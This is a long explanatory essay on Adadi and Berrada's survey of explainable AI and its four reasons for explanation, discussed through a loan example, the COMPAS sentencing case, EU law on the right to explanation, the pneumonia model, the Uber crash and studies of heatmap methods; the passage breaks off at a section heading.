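# Amina Adadi's four reasons for explainable AI: to justify, control, improve and discover

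## The 2018 survey and its argument for explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research on making the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Work on it began in the mid-1970s and faded as researchers turned to accuracy. Interest returned when AI systems that nobody could follow began to influence medical, legal and financial decisions. Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada's 2018 survey of the field, *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, is one of the most cited works of that revival. It argues that AI systems need explaining for at least four reasons: to justify their decisions, to control the systems, to improve them and to discover new knowledge from them.

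Adadi and Berrada were then at Sidi Mohamed Ben Abdellah University in Fez, Morocco, and published the survey in IEEE Access in September 2018. They meant it as "an entry point" for researchers and practitioners, and many seem to have used it that way. The academic index Scinapse listed 3,869 citations of the survey in April 2026.

For *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, Adadi and her co-author searched Scopus, Google Scholar, four other databases and preprints for work from 2004 to 2018 that paired a word like "interpretable" or "black box" with a term from AI. They then followed up references and citations, ending with 381 papers. They drew the four reasons from these papers, so the list records researchers' stated motives, which may differ from what patients or borrowers would ask for. They also noticed that the papers hardly ever drew on social science, although explanation is a social activity.

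### Black boxes and explanations

A bank could decide on loans using a short list of rules: refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of a year's income, refuse anyone who has missed two payments in the past twelve months, and lend to everybody else. These rules are an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to follow directly. A refused applicant can read the list and find which rule led to the refusal.

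The bank could instead train a neural network, a program that learns from past loans by adjusting many thousands of numbers called weights. The network takes in two hundred facts about the applicant and puts out a score. The staff can look at every weight and still not know why this applicant scored 0.31. Such a network is called a black-box model because people can see its outputs but cannot follow how it reaches them. Guidotti (2025), in *Data Mining 2 Explainability*, also applies the term to a model whose internals the observer does not know, so even the short list of rules would be a black box if the bank kept it secret.

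The bank can explain the refusal by running a second program that varies the applicant's figures and shows which of them lowered the score. This is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output without changing the model. An explanation of one prediction is usually called local and an explanation of the whole model's behaviour global, terms that *Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024) also uses. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what really determined the output, which post hoc explanations do not always do.

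Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared two of these methods. Sensitivity analysis scores each input by how steeply the output *f* changes when that input changes a little: *R*ᵢ = |∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ|. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through the network, dividing the output among the inputs so that their shares add up to the output: Σ*R*ᵢ = *f*(*x*). For the loan, sensitivity analysis would show which figure moves the score most when changed slightly, while layer-wise relevance propagation would show how much of the score each figure contributed.

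Sensitivity analysis and relevance propagation can give quite different answers. On a photograph that a network had correctly labelled "rooster", sensitivity analysis picks out some yellow flowers in front of the bird, because removing them would reveal more of it. Relevance propagation picks out the red comb and wattle. Samek and colleagues then took 5,040 images and overwrote patches of them with random values, starting with the patches that each method ranked highest. The network's score fell much faster with relevance propagation's ranking, which is good evidence that this method had better identified what the network relied on.

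### The argument, premise by premise

The case for explanation in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* comes to four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI systems now take part in decisions that matter.
2. The most accurate of these systems are black boxes.
3. People need to justify what the systems decide, to control them, to improve them and to learn from them.
4. Each of those things takes an explanation.

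So AI systems need explaining.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The survey notes that people had grown used to software that picks films and friends for them, but more is at stake in a diagnosis. For the second premise, it contrasts deep neural networks with the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules supplied by specialists and could list the chain of rules behind any conclusion. Deep neural networks predict better than those rigid systems, but people cannot interpret their many layers of weights. Experiments since 2018 have given reason to doubt that accuracy requires this opacity.

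The third premise consists of the four reasons for explainable AI. The first is to justify decisions. Adadi and Berrada hold that someone who asks for an explanation of a decision usually wants reasons why the outcome was acceptable, rather than a description of how the system computed it. Such reasons matter most when the decision is a surprise, and they allow an organisation to defend its fairness and comply with the law. The second reason is control, since people who understand how a system behaves can find its unknown weaknesses and correct errors quickly. The third is improvement, because users who know why a system produced an output will know how to make the system better. The fourth is discovery. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, played the board game Go far better than any human, and Adadi and Berrada would like such a machine to explain the strategy it had learned. They suggest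 that explainable systems may one day teach people unknown laws of biology, chemistry and physics.

Adadi and Berrada say there are at least four reasons for explainable AI, and they acknowledge that these overlap. For example, an engineer who finds and fixes a fault both controls the system and improves it.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, where the authors' claims differ in strength. They write that explanation helps to prevent failures and that a model people understand is easier to improve, but that only explainable systems will do for discovery. An engineer can retrain a network on better data without learning why the old version failed, so for control and improvement the argument establishes at most that explanation is useful.

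Later writers repeated the list with small changes, mostly to the first reason. According to the systematic review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), explanations should increase the "justifiability" of decisions. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) combines justification with compliance with a legal right to explanation, while *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) narrows it to making sure that bias did not produce an unfair decision. These are different requirements, since a bank could send a letter that satisfies the law and still discriminate. Improvement and discovery changed less. Both appear in much the same terms among the goals listed in *Explainability won't save AI*, a policy article from the Washington think tank Brookings.

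### Where the list came from

Thirteen months before the survey, Samek and colleagues gave four reasons that closely match the survey's. They called theirs the most important arguments for explainability.

| Samek and colleagues, 2017 | Adadi and Berrada, 2018 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of the system | Explain to control | From checking a system before anyone trusts it to finding and correcting its errors generally |
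| Improvement of the system | Explain to improve | Very little |
| Learning from the system | Explain to discover | Very little; both lists use Go as the example and hope for new scientific laws |
| Compliance to legislation | Explain to justify | The law becomes one part of a wider demand for reasons, fairness and trust |

The first row fits least well. Samek and colleagues wanted a human expert to be able to validate every far-reaching decision, and a doctor who does so is looking for a justification as much as for a fault. Their compliance reason also partly anticipated the later one, to justify, since their example was a person who wanted to know why a bank had refused them a loan.

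Adadi and Berrada almost certainly knew the earlier paper. *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* describes layer-wise relevance propagation in nearly the same words, and its discussion of the four reasons ends by naming verification, improvement and new insight as the benefits of XAI. They could also have found the list elsewhere. In *Tutorial Interpretable Machine Learning*, Samek and Müller (2017) told a conference audience that interpretability serves to verify a classifier, improve it and learn from it, and they listed the sciences separately. The survey mainly changed the ranking, moving justification from last to first. It also redefined justification as giving people reasons, with legal compliance as one use of them.

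### Norvig's objection

Adadi and Berrada did not think that every system needs explaining, and they reported an objection that Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, made in a speech in Sydney on 22 June 2017. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* quotes him on what psychologists have found about people: "They make a decision first, and then you ask". The explanation they give afterwards may not be the true one. Norvig expected the same to happen with machines, with one system trained to produce the answer and another to produce an explanation of it.

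His example was a bank that turns down a loan applicant and tells him that he lacked collateral. That may be the real reason, or the real reason may be the colour of his skin, and the applicant cannot tell which from the explanation. Anyone who looks at the bank's decisions over a wide variety of cases, however, can see a bias that no single decision reveals.

According to the survey, Norvig holds that people can judge a system's credibility simply by watching its outputs over time. That is stronger than what he said in Sydney, where he called explanations good to have but also asked for other checks. In an interview for AI Podcast's *Peter Norvig*, he similarly said that he preferred to talk about trust, validation and verification "rather than just about explainability". But David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's Watson project, told Axios' *The battle behind making machines more human-like*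 (2017) that he needed an explanation so he could critique it.

Norvig is right about bias, since discrimination is a pattern across cases and a fluent explanation can hide it. It is harder to settle whether a good track record makes explanation unnecessary. Stefan Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has replied to several writers who think it does.

Some argue, as Norvig did, that people explain badly too. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it works. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that those doctors could still give their reason for prescribing it, which was that patients with similar symptoms had got better. People ask for an explanation of the decision, not of the drug's chemistry. This does not fully answer Norvig's worry that the stated reason may be false, but even a false reason gives a loan applicant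 something to test. If the bank says he lacked collateral, he can produce the deeds to his house or find a neighbour who had less and got the loan. A score alone gives him nothing specific to challenge. Showing that the bank's reason was false does require looking at its other decisions, so explanations and records need to be used together, as Norvig wanted.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, adds that a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In one experiment that he cites, participants had to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They scored 55.5 per cent alone and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, because they mostly kept their own answer when they disagreed with it. In another, with 181 professional recruiters, those using a system with 85 per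 cent accuracy put in less effort and did worse than those using one with 75 per cent accuracy.

Explanations would not necessarily have helped. Buijsman concedes that in most studies the usual kinds, such as scores for the importance of each input, improved people's decisions little or not at all. He points out that participants were also no better at predicting the system's outputs, and concludes that the explanations had not given them real understanding. He may be right, and in a few studies explanations designed for the task did reduce overreliance. But this part of his argument depends on better explanations than most users can get now.

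His other argument is that even if the system's decisions were as good as anyone could wish, people would still be owed a way to present their case, to dispute the reasoning when they accept the facts, and to plan their lives around rules they can understand. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), one of Buijsman's sources, discusses a job application that an algorithm rejects and argues that the applicant is entitled to know why. She can tell from a table of error rates whether the system is acceptable overall, but not whether it made a mistake about her, so Norvig's remedy falls short on that point.

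### When explanation is worth its cost

*Peeking Inside the Black-Box* acknowledges that explanation also takes considerable resources, both when developers build it in and when users question the system. The paper therefore makes the need for explanation depend on how opaque the system is and how well its field of use tolerates error. If people can already follow a system, they need little further explanation. A system that targets advertisements can get by with a low level of explainability because its mistakes have little consequence. A system that diagnoses disease needs far more, since a mistake can harm a patient and discourage hospitals from using such systems.

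The health-care survey *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* also considers whether the system has yet proved itself in practice. This partly supports Norvig, because one of the needs for explanation shrinks as the system's record grows. In medicine that need may shrink slowly, because developers often find it hard to test a system adequately before doctors start to use it.

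Buijsman also thinks that much depends on how close the system's output is to the final decision. He describes a health insurer whose system pays straightforward claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Customers whose claims are rejected can get reasons from the person who rejected them, though nobody can explain the system. He also describes a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that suggests which tests to run next and leaves the diagnosis to doctors, who can explain it from the test results. In both cases the stakes are high and the model is opaque, so the survey's two conditions would call for a highly explainable system, but Buijsman thinks explaining the decision is enough.

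The two conditions fit justification and control better than discovery, because they measure the danger of a mistake, which is what makes people want justification and control. Samek and colleagues remark that the opacity of AlphaGo, the forerunner of AlphaGo Zero, did not matter during its match against Lee Sedol, and a bad move in a board game does no physical harm. A Go program therefore needs no explanation if the test is tolerance for error, yet the survey itself uses Go as its example of a system that people should want explained.

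## Explaining to justify: trust, law and accountability

Adadi and Berrada expected justification to give reasons to the person who asked for them, let outsiders audit decisions, and lead people to trust the system. But most of the methods in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* describe how a model behaves, and showing that its behavior was acceptable takes a further step.

### One refused loan

Suppose that Anna applies to the bank with the neural network, which lends to anyone who scores at least 0.50. She scores 0.31 and the bank refuses her. Suppose too that an investigator with full access to the network can work out exactly how far each fact about Anna moved her score. (Real networks rarely divide up so neatly, because the effect of one input depends on the others.)

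| | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Starting point: the average applicant | 0.55 |
| Anna's income | +0.05 |
| Anna's debts, 30 per cent of a year's income | −0.04 |
| Anna's postcode | −0.25 |
| Anna's score | 0.31 |

The faithful explanation is that Anna's postcode cost her the loan. Without its effect she would have scored 0.56.

A justification would have to show that the postcode is an acceptable ground for refusal. The investigator finds in the bank's records that 4 per cent of borrowers from Anna's district fail to repay, the same as borrowers elsewhere with similar incomes and debts. Most people in the district belong to an ethnic minority, and the network penalises the postcode because it was trained on the decisions of earlier loan officers, who turned down most applicants from there. The explanation is true, and it shows that the decision was unjustified.

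The bank could also write to Anna that her debts counted against her. This is correct and sounds sensible, so she may well accept it. But if she cut her debts to the average and applied again, she would score 0.35 and the bank would still refuse her.

Another applicant, Ben, lives in the same district, owes 90 per cent of a year's income and has missed six payments. The network gives him 0.28, again mostly because of his postcode. The bank has excellent reasons to refuse him, and under its old list of rules it would have done so on two grounds. His refusal is justified even though the network reached it for a bad reason.

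Lawyers make a similar distinction. In *How should an explanation be?*, Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025) argue that a justification must show that the decision was correct, fair and lawful. This depends partly on facts that studying the model would not reveal, such as whether the bank had a right to collect the data.

### How much must a justification reveal about the model?

Adadi and Berrada's example from the courts is Loomis v. Wisconsin. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and referred to his high score on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company that sold COMPAS kept secret how it weighed the inputs, and Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016. It reasoned that he could check the answers that went into the score and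 that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also ruled that a score must not decide a sentence and that future reports must carry written warnings about the program's limits.

The court thus accepted that the sentence could be justified without explaining the score. That is reasonable if the score did not affect the sentence. But if the judge would have given Loomis four years without the score, the other grounds justify four years, and the remaining two depend on a calculation that nobody in the courtroom could examine.

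An explanation of such a score might not need to be very deep. The philosopher Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that people can usually assess a decision if a brief explanation lets them predict what the system will do in other cases. The explanation need not be complete, or even match how the system actually computes its result. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three reasons that mattered to its members, and scans of the members' brains would not help. Likewise, someone who learned that a risk program links Hispanic heritage with criminality would know enough to contest the score.

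Zerilli's test works well on Anna's loan. "The network marks down people from your district" is short and predicts other refusals, while the bank's story about her debts stops predicting refusals as soon as she reduces them. The test is harder to apply to COMPAS. A 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that two facts, age and number of previous convictions, predict *reoffending* about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses 137. Zerilli cites the study as evidence that the two facts suffice to predict COMPAS's scores. But two methods can be equally accurate and still disagree about many individuals, so a defendant could not rely on the simple rule to explain his own score.

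Zerilli also concedes that an explanation might cite race when the model never received it and instead used criminal history and age, which are correlated with race. Zerilli calls such an explanation misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. That seems right for a defendant deciding whether to complain, but an engineer repairing the model needs to know which inputs to look at. And if a system relies on a correlation that nobody understands, people can know the reason for its output and still be unable to judge whether that reason is good.

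Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further and argue that one can justify a decision without explaining the model. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of the act. An appeal judge assesses the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion, not what really moved the trial judge. Similarly, a patient who is low in the queue for a kidney should hear why that place is right, given the patient's need, the likely benefit and the claims of others. They think that post hoc methods are meant to provide motivating reasons but cannot, because they fit a simple model to the black box after the event.

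This account works better for Ben, whose refusal the bank can defend on its merits, than for Anna. Babic and colleagues admit that an appeal judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, and they give as an example of a moral commitment that race should never affect a patient's place in the queue for kidneys. Nobody can enforce that commitment without finding out what did affect it. They are right that an explanation is never a justification, but some justifications need a faithful explanation as evidence, especially where discrimination is possible.

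### When the explainer has something to lose

An investigator with full access to the network had no reason to mislead Anna, but in practice her explanation would come from the bank. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, think this difference is crucial. They call a context cooperative when everyone involved wants the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model, and adversarial when the person explaining and the person affected have opposed interests. If a bank expects an applicant to use its explanation against it, it has an incentive to make the decision look incontestable.

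It can do so without lying. A counterfactual, a common kind of post hoc explanation, describes a change in the applicant's circumstances that would have reversed the decision. If an extra €20,000 of income would have raised Anna's score by 0.20, to 0.51, the bank can truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she had earned that much more. She would also have got it with a different postcode, but the bank chooses which explanation to put in the letter. Methods that score the importance of each input leave similar room for choice, and Bordt and colleagues argue that a bank could exploit it in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

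They also don't think that inspection solves the problem. An examiner with little access can at most check that the explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with more access would do better to test the decisions directly. They conclude that local post hoc explanations are pointless or even harmful in adversarial contexts. A society that will not allow the bank this much discretion must forbid the black box and require an interpretable or otherwise constrained model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also favours this remedy for high-stakes decisions.

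Even a selective letter gives Anna something to test, so "pointless" is too strong. If she comes back with €20,000 more and nothing else has changed, the bank must either lend to her or find another reason. Babic and colleagues defend a right to justification as a check on power for much the same reason. But the argument does show that a bank cannot prove its decisions fair by running a standard explanation method and posting the result. Zerilli assumes that good faith is no problem because the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives, but the argument also shows that the bank using such a system can have them.

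In 2017, Samek listed compliance with legislation among the reasons for explainability. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, later divided research on explanation into two cultures. BLUE XAI serves customers and patients and deals with responsibility, law, trust and ethics, so its explanations must be simple. RED XAI serves developers and researchers who want to explore and debug a model, so its explanations must be faithful to the model and can be as complicated as necessary. They found that highly cited surveys from 2023 concentrated on BLUE XAI, and they argue that the field should shift its effort to RED XAI, which it has neglected and on which the safety of AI systems depends.

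Their title sounds more opposed to justification than they are. They treat the cultures as complementary and mainly argue about where researchers should work next. Still, their division nearly matches the one between adversarial and cooperative contexts. Control, improvement and discovery are mostly done by people who want to know the truth about a model, whereas justification often involves someone who would prefer that others not know it.

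### More trust and better-placed trust

Adadi and Berrada expected people to trust a system whose decisions an organisation could defend. Anna's case suggests that an explanation should sometimes reduce trust instead. Babic and colleagues describe a simple, open and otherwise fair program for allocating organs that marks patients down by a tenth if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who understood it would trust it less. People also trust things they do not understand, such as paracetamol, because they trust the trials and regulators behind it.

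People should rely on a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Suppose a system advises on 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 80 right. Someone who always follows the advice will make 80 correct decisions. Someone who follows the good advice and overrules 15 of the 20 mistakes will make 95, while trusting the system less. A questionnaire that asks people how much they trust a system doesn't measure whether they rely on it at the right times.

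Adadi and Berrada cite an early version of one of the best-known experiments on this, which was still under way when their survey appeared. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment and either showed or hid its formula, while its predictions stayed practically the same. The researchers measured whether people could predict the model's output, how closely they followed it and whether they noticed its errors.

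The final version, published in 2021, covered several experiments with a total of 3,800 participants. People who saw the formula with two facts were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see a formula were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, for example on an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, apparently because the extra information overloaded them.

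A recent study of air traffic control is more encouraging about acceptance. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) worked with 11 experienced controllers and 10 students at a training school in Toulouse. A program searched for ways to reroute aircraft that were on course to pass too close to one another. One display showed only the program's proposed solution, and the other added a heatmap of the routes it had explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. Every participant used both displays, in varying order, and wore a headset that recorded brain activity.

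Participants were more willing to use the program with the heatmap, though the difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). The brain recordings also indicated a lower mental workload with the heatmap (*p* = 0.034). The heatmap made no significant difference to how much participants thought the program would help their work, or to a measure of acceptance taken from the recordings.

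The interviews were less favourable. Controllers had limited trust in the program with either display, and the experienced ones ended up preferring the plain solution because the heatmap could clutter the screen and hide critical information. Some participants, especially students, began to doubt their own solutions when the program proposed a different one. Cartocci and colleagues call their results exploratory, and they tested only 21 people. The experiment also compared two displays rather than good and bad advice, so it cannot show whether the heatmap helped controllers reject a poor route. Greater willingness to use a system does not answer that question, on which the apartment experiments had poor results.

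### The right to an explanation

The survey cites a "right to explanation" in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018, though scholars were already arguing over whether the right existed. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such decisions, the person affected can usually demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 add a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Only Recital 71 explicitly mentions an explanation of a decision, and it is part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding.

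Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that it required only general information about how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision. In 2022 Bordt and colleagues still found the legal position unclear.

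On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the right to an explanation of automated decisions, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet CK's credit score was good, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person affected has a right to an explanation that enables them to understand and challenge the decision.

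The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. It does not have to disclose its algorithm, as the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF explains in *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. The court also thought that a bare formula would not be intelligible enough. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the information to an authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests.

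The CJEU also suggested that a company might explain how much a change in the person's data would have altered the result. Such a counterfactual explanation would let the bank tell Anna about her income while leaving out her postcode. The duty to describe what the company *actually applied* gives her a better argument, since it comes close to requiring a faithful explanation.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. When an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, people seriously affected by the decision can ask the organisation to explain clearly what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that a machine makes alone, so the new right is most useful where an employee makes the final decision using a score. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues note that the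 new right applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to the leasing federation Leaseurope, the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, except when its purpose is to detect fraud.

Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the obligations for listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Orrick explains in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amended *Article 113* keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026 and makes no exception for Article 86, so the right to an explanation appears to be in force already. But the postponed part includes the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so an organisation could argue that until December 2027 no system on the list legally counts as high-risk and nobody can yet use the right.

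### What else accountability takes

Besides an explanation, Anna needs someone at the bank who must answer her objections and has the authority to reverse the decision, because even a perfect explanation would not get her the loan. The GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest a decision serve this purpose if the employee who reviews the case does more than repeat the score to her.

Some cases need an outside body, such as a court. The Dutch government used a program called SyRI to look for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. According to Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, the District Court of The Hague ruled the system unlawful in 2020 because the state had not provided enough information for people to understand its decisions or be convinced they were lawful. To reach that result, the court needed the power to demand information from the government and to act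 when the government failed to supply it, but it did not need to explain any individual's risk score.

An outside body can also compare decisions across many applicants, which was Norvig's remedy for hidden bias. To make this possible, the bank has to record the data it held on each person, the version of the network it used, the score and the outcome. A regulator could then use these records to rescore past applicants with the effect of the postcode removed and find everyone the bank had wrongly refused. Correcting only Anna's score would not help the other applicants from her district.

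## Explaining to control and to improve: finding and mending faults

Once the bank learns that its network penalises Anna's postcode, it can stop using the network's scores for people from her district, or it can change the network so that the postcode no longer affects the scores. The first option seems to be an example of control and the second of improvement, which *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* lists as separate reasons for wanting an explanation.

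### One reason or two?

Adadi and Berrada use "control" mainly to mean debugging, and they associate correcting errors quickly with low-stakes situations. Fixing a bug also improves the model, so control and improvement overlap.

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Goals of Interpretability* takes its list from the survey but merges control with improvement, leaving three goals. Molnar reads control as debugging, which he counts as improvement. Joshua Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, uses "control" differently. He argues that explanations help to keep AI under meaningful human control because people who can justify a course of action can take responsibility for it. Control in this sense has more to do with justification than with debugging.

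Control and improvement are probably easiest to tell apart if control means detecting a fault and preventing it from doing harm, and improvement means changing the model so that it works better. Either can happen without the other. A bank that scraps its faulty network has controlled the fault without improving the model. Molnar improved a model that had no particular fault. In a competition to forecast water supply, he found that snow in the surrounding mountains was the model's most important input, so he tried other sources of snow data, which helped improve the forecasts.

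### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained neural networks to predict which pneumonia patients a hospital should admit and which it could treat as outpatients. The survey reports that the networks were far more accurate than classical statistical methods. But they had also learned to rate patients with asthma as less likely to die, and therefore not in need of a hospital bed, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

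The pattern in the records was real. Hospitals treated asthma patients earlier and more aggressively with antibiotics, so fewer of them died. The model had no data on this treatment and linked the low death rate to asthma itself.

Suppose that 10 in 100 pneumonia patients die, but only 5 in 100 of those who also have asthma, because they get faster treatment. Suppose also that 20 in 100 of the patients with asthma would die if the hospital sent them home. A model that predicts 5 in 100 deaths for this group is correct as long as the hospital doesn't act on the prediction. If the hospital starts sending these patients home because of it, 20 in 100 will die.

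The survey credits extensive testing with the discovery, while Molnar says that researchers noticed only because they used an interpretable model. Molnar's version is more plausible, since a test on past patients would have confirmed the prediction. One suitable kind of interpretable model is a generalised additive model, which gives each input its own contribution and adds them up:

score = *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(blood pressure) + …

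A doctor can look at the asthma term alone and see that it lowers the predicted risk when it should raise it. This is enough for control, because the hospital can then refuse to use the model, or admit every asthma patient whatever the score, without knowing how the pattern arose.

Improving the model is harder. If engineers delete the asthma term, the model will treat these patients like everyone else and predict about 10 deaths in 100, half the true risk of sending them home. It may also recover the old pattern from a related input, such as a prescription for an inhaler. The correct figure of 20 deaths in 100 isn't in the records, because the hospital did not send such patients home. Engineers would have to get it from doctors' judgement or from other data. The explanation locates the fault but doesn't supply the correct figure, so it is too optimistic to claim, as the survey does, that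 people who know why a system gave an output will know how to improve it.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The survey, published six months later, relied on a press report in which anonymous sources claimed that the software had registered an object ahead but treated it like a plastic bag or a tumbleweed. Adadi and Berrada concluded that only an explainable system could clear up what had happened and ultimately prevent such crashes.

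The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, did clear it up, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber gave the investigators the car's recorded data and a playback of its sensor readings, which they used to reconstruct how the software had classified the woman and the path it had predicted for her.

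| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
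| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. Uber also had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software finally detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had built in because it worried about false alarms. By then the car could not stop in time within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a collision. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and hit her at 39 mph.

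The NTSB nevertheless attributed the probable cause to the operator in the driver's seat, who was there to take over if the system failed. A camera inside the car showed that she spent 34 per cent of the time in motion looking down towards where she had put her phone, including most of the last six seconds. The agency also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators.

The investigators used logs and video, and none of their main findings depends on knowing why the classification kept changing. So they did not need an explainable system in the sense of most of the survey, which is largely about methods for explaining black-box models. But the logs were so useful because the software worked in stages that people could name: it detected an object, classified it, predicted its path and planned a response. If a single neural network had turned camera images directly into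 steering, the equivalent of the discarded positions would have been much harder to find. Adadi and Berrada were right to the extent that somebody had to build the system so that people could follow its steps.

An on-screen explanation would not have prevented the crash, because the operator was looking at her phone. Uber's engineers might have found the fault earlier if they had looked for it, since the company's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times.

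### Do explanations expose faults?

A doctor who reads the asthma term already knows that asthma is dangerous, and so is better placed than an engineer who doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the engineer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted faults in image classifiers by adding a hospital's tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. In X-rays of children's hands, for example, they put the tag on every image from before puberty, so that a network could learn to classify images by the tag instead of the bones.

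To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as defective if it then assigned more than 85 per cent of these images to the tagged class, and as sound only if it assigned fewer than 10 per cent to that class.

They then compared heatmaps of the parts of an image that mattered most to each network. On their similarity score, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. An ideal heatmap for a defective network would highlight only the tag. On tagged hand X-rays, three of the four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.67 against this ideal and the fourth scored 0.81, so an engineer who suspected the tag could have confirmed it. But the heatmaps of sound networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal, so the engineer could easily have blamed a sound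 network. All the methods struggled with the blurred background.

When the X-rays had no tag, the heatmaps from sound and defective networks had similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods do not reveal an unknown fault. On their own scale, though, a score below 0.4 means the heatmaps looked quite different. Finding a fault this way is difficult mainly because an engineer normally has one network and no sound copy to compare it with.

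They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. Some participants heard beforehand that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
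|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the defective model. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on something the user names, such as stripes, so the user has to think of stripes first. The results are still a little better than the paper's title suggests, because explanations raised some doubt even without a warning. Unwarned people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the defective model a point lower than the sound one, while those who saw no explanation rated the two the same.

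A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposed a way to score every type of explanation on one scale when the fault is not known in advance. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective". Better methods may exist, but an engineer using the ones that Adebayo and colleagues tested would still do best to start with a suspicion about what the fault is.

### From finding a fault to mending it

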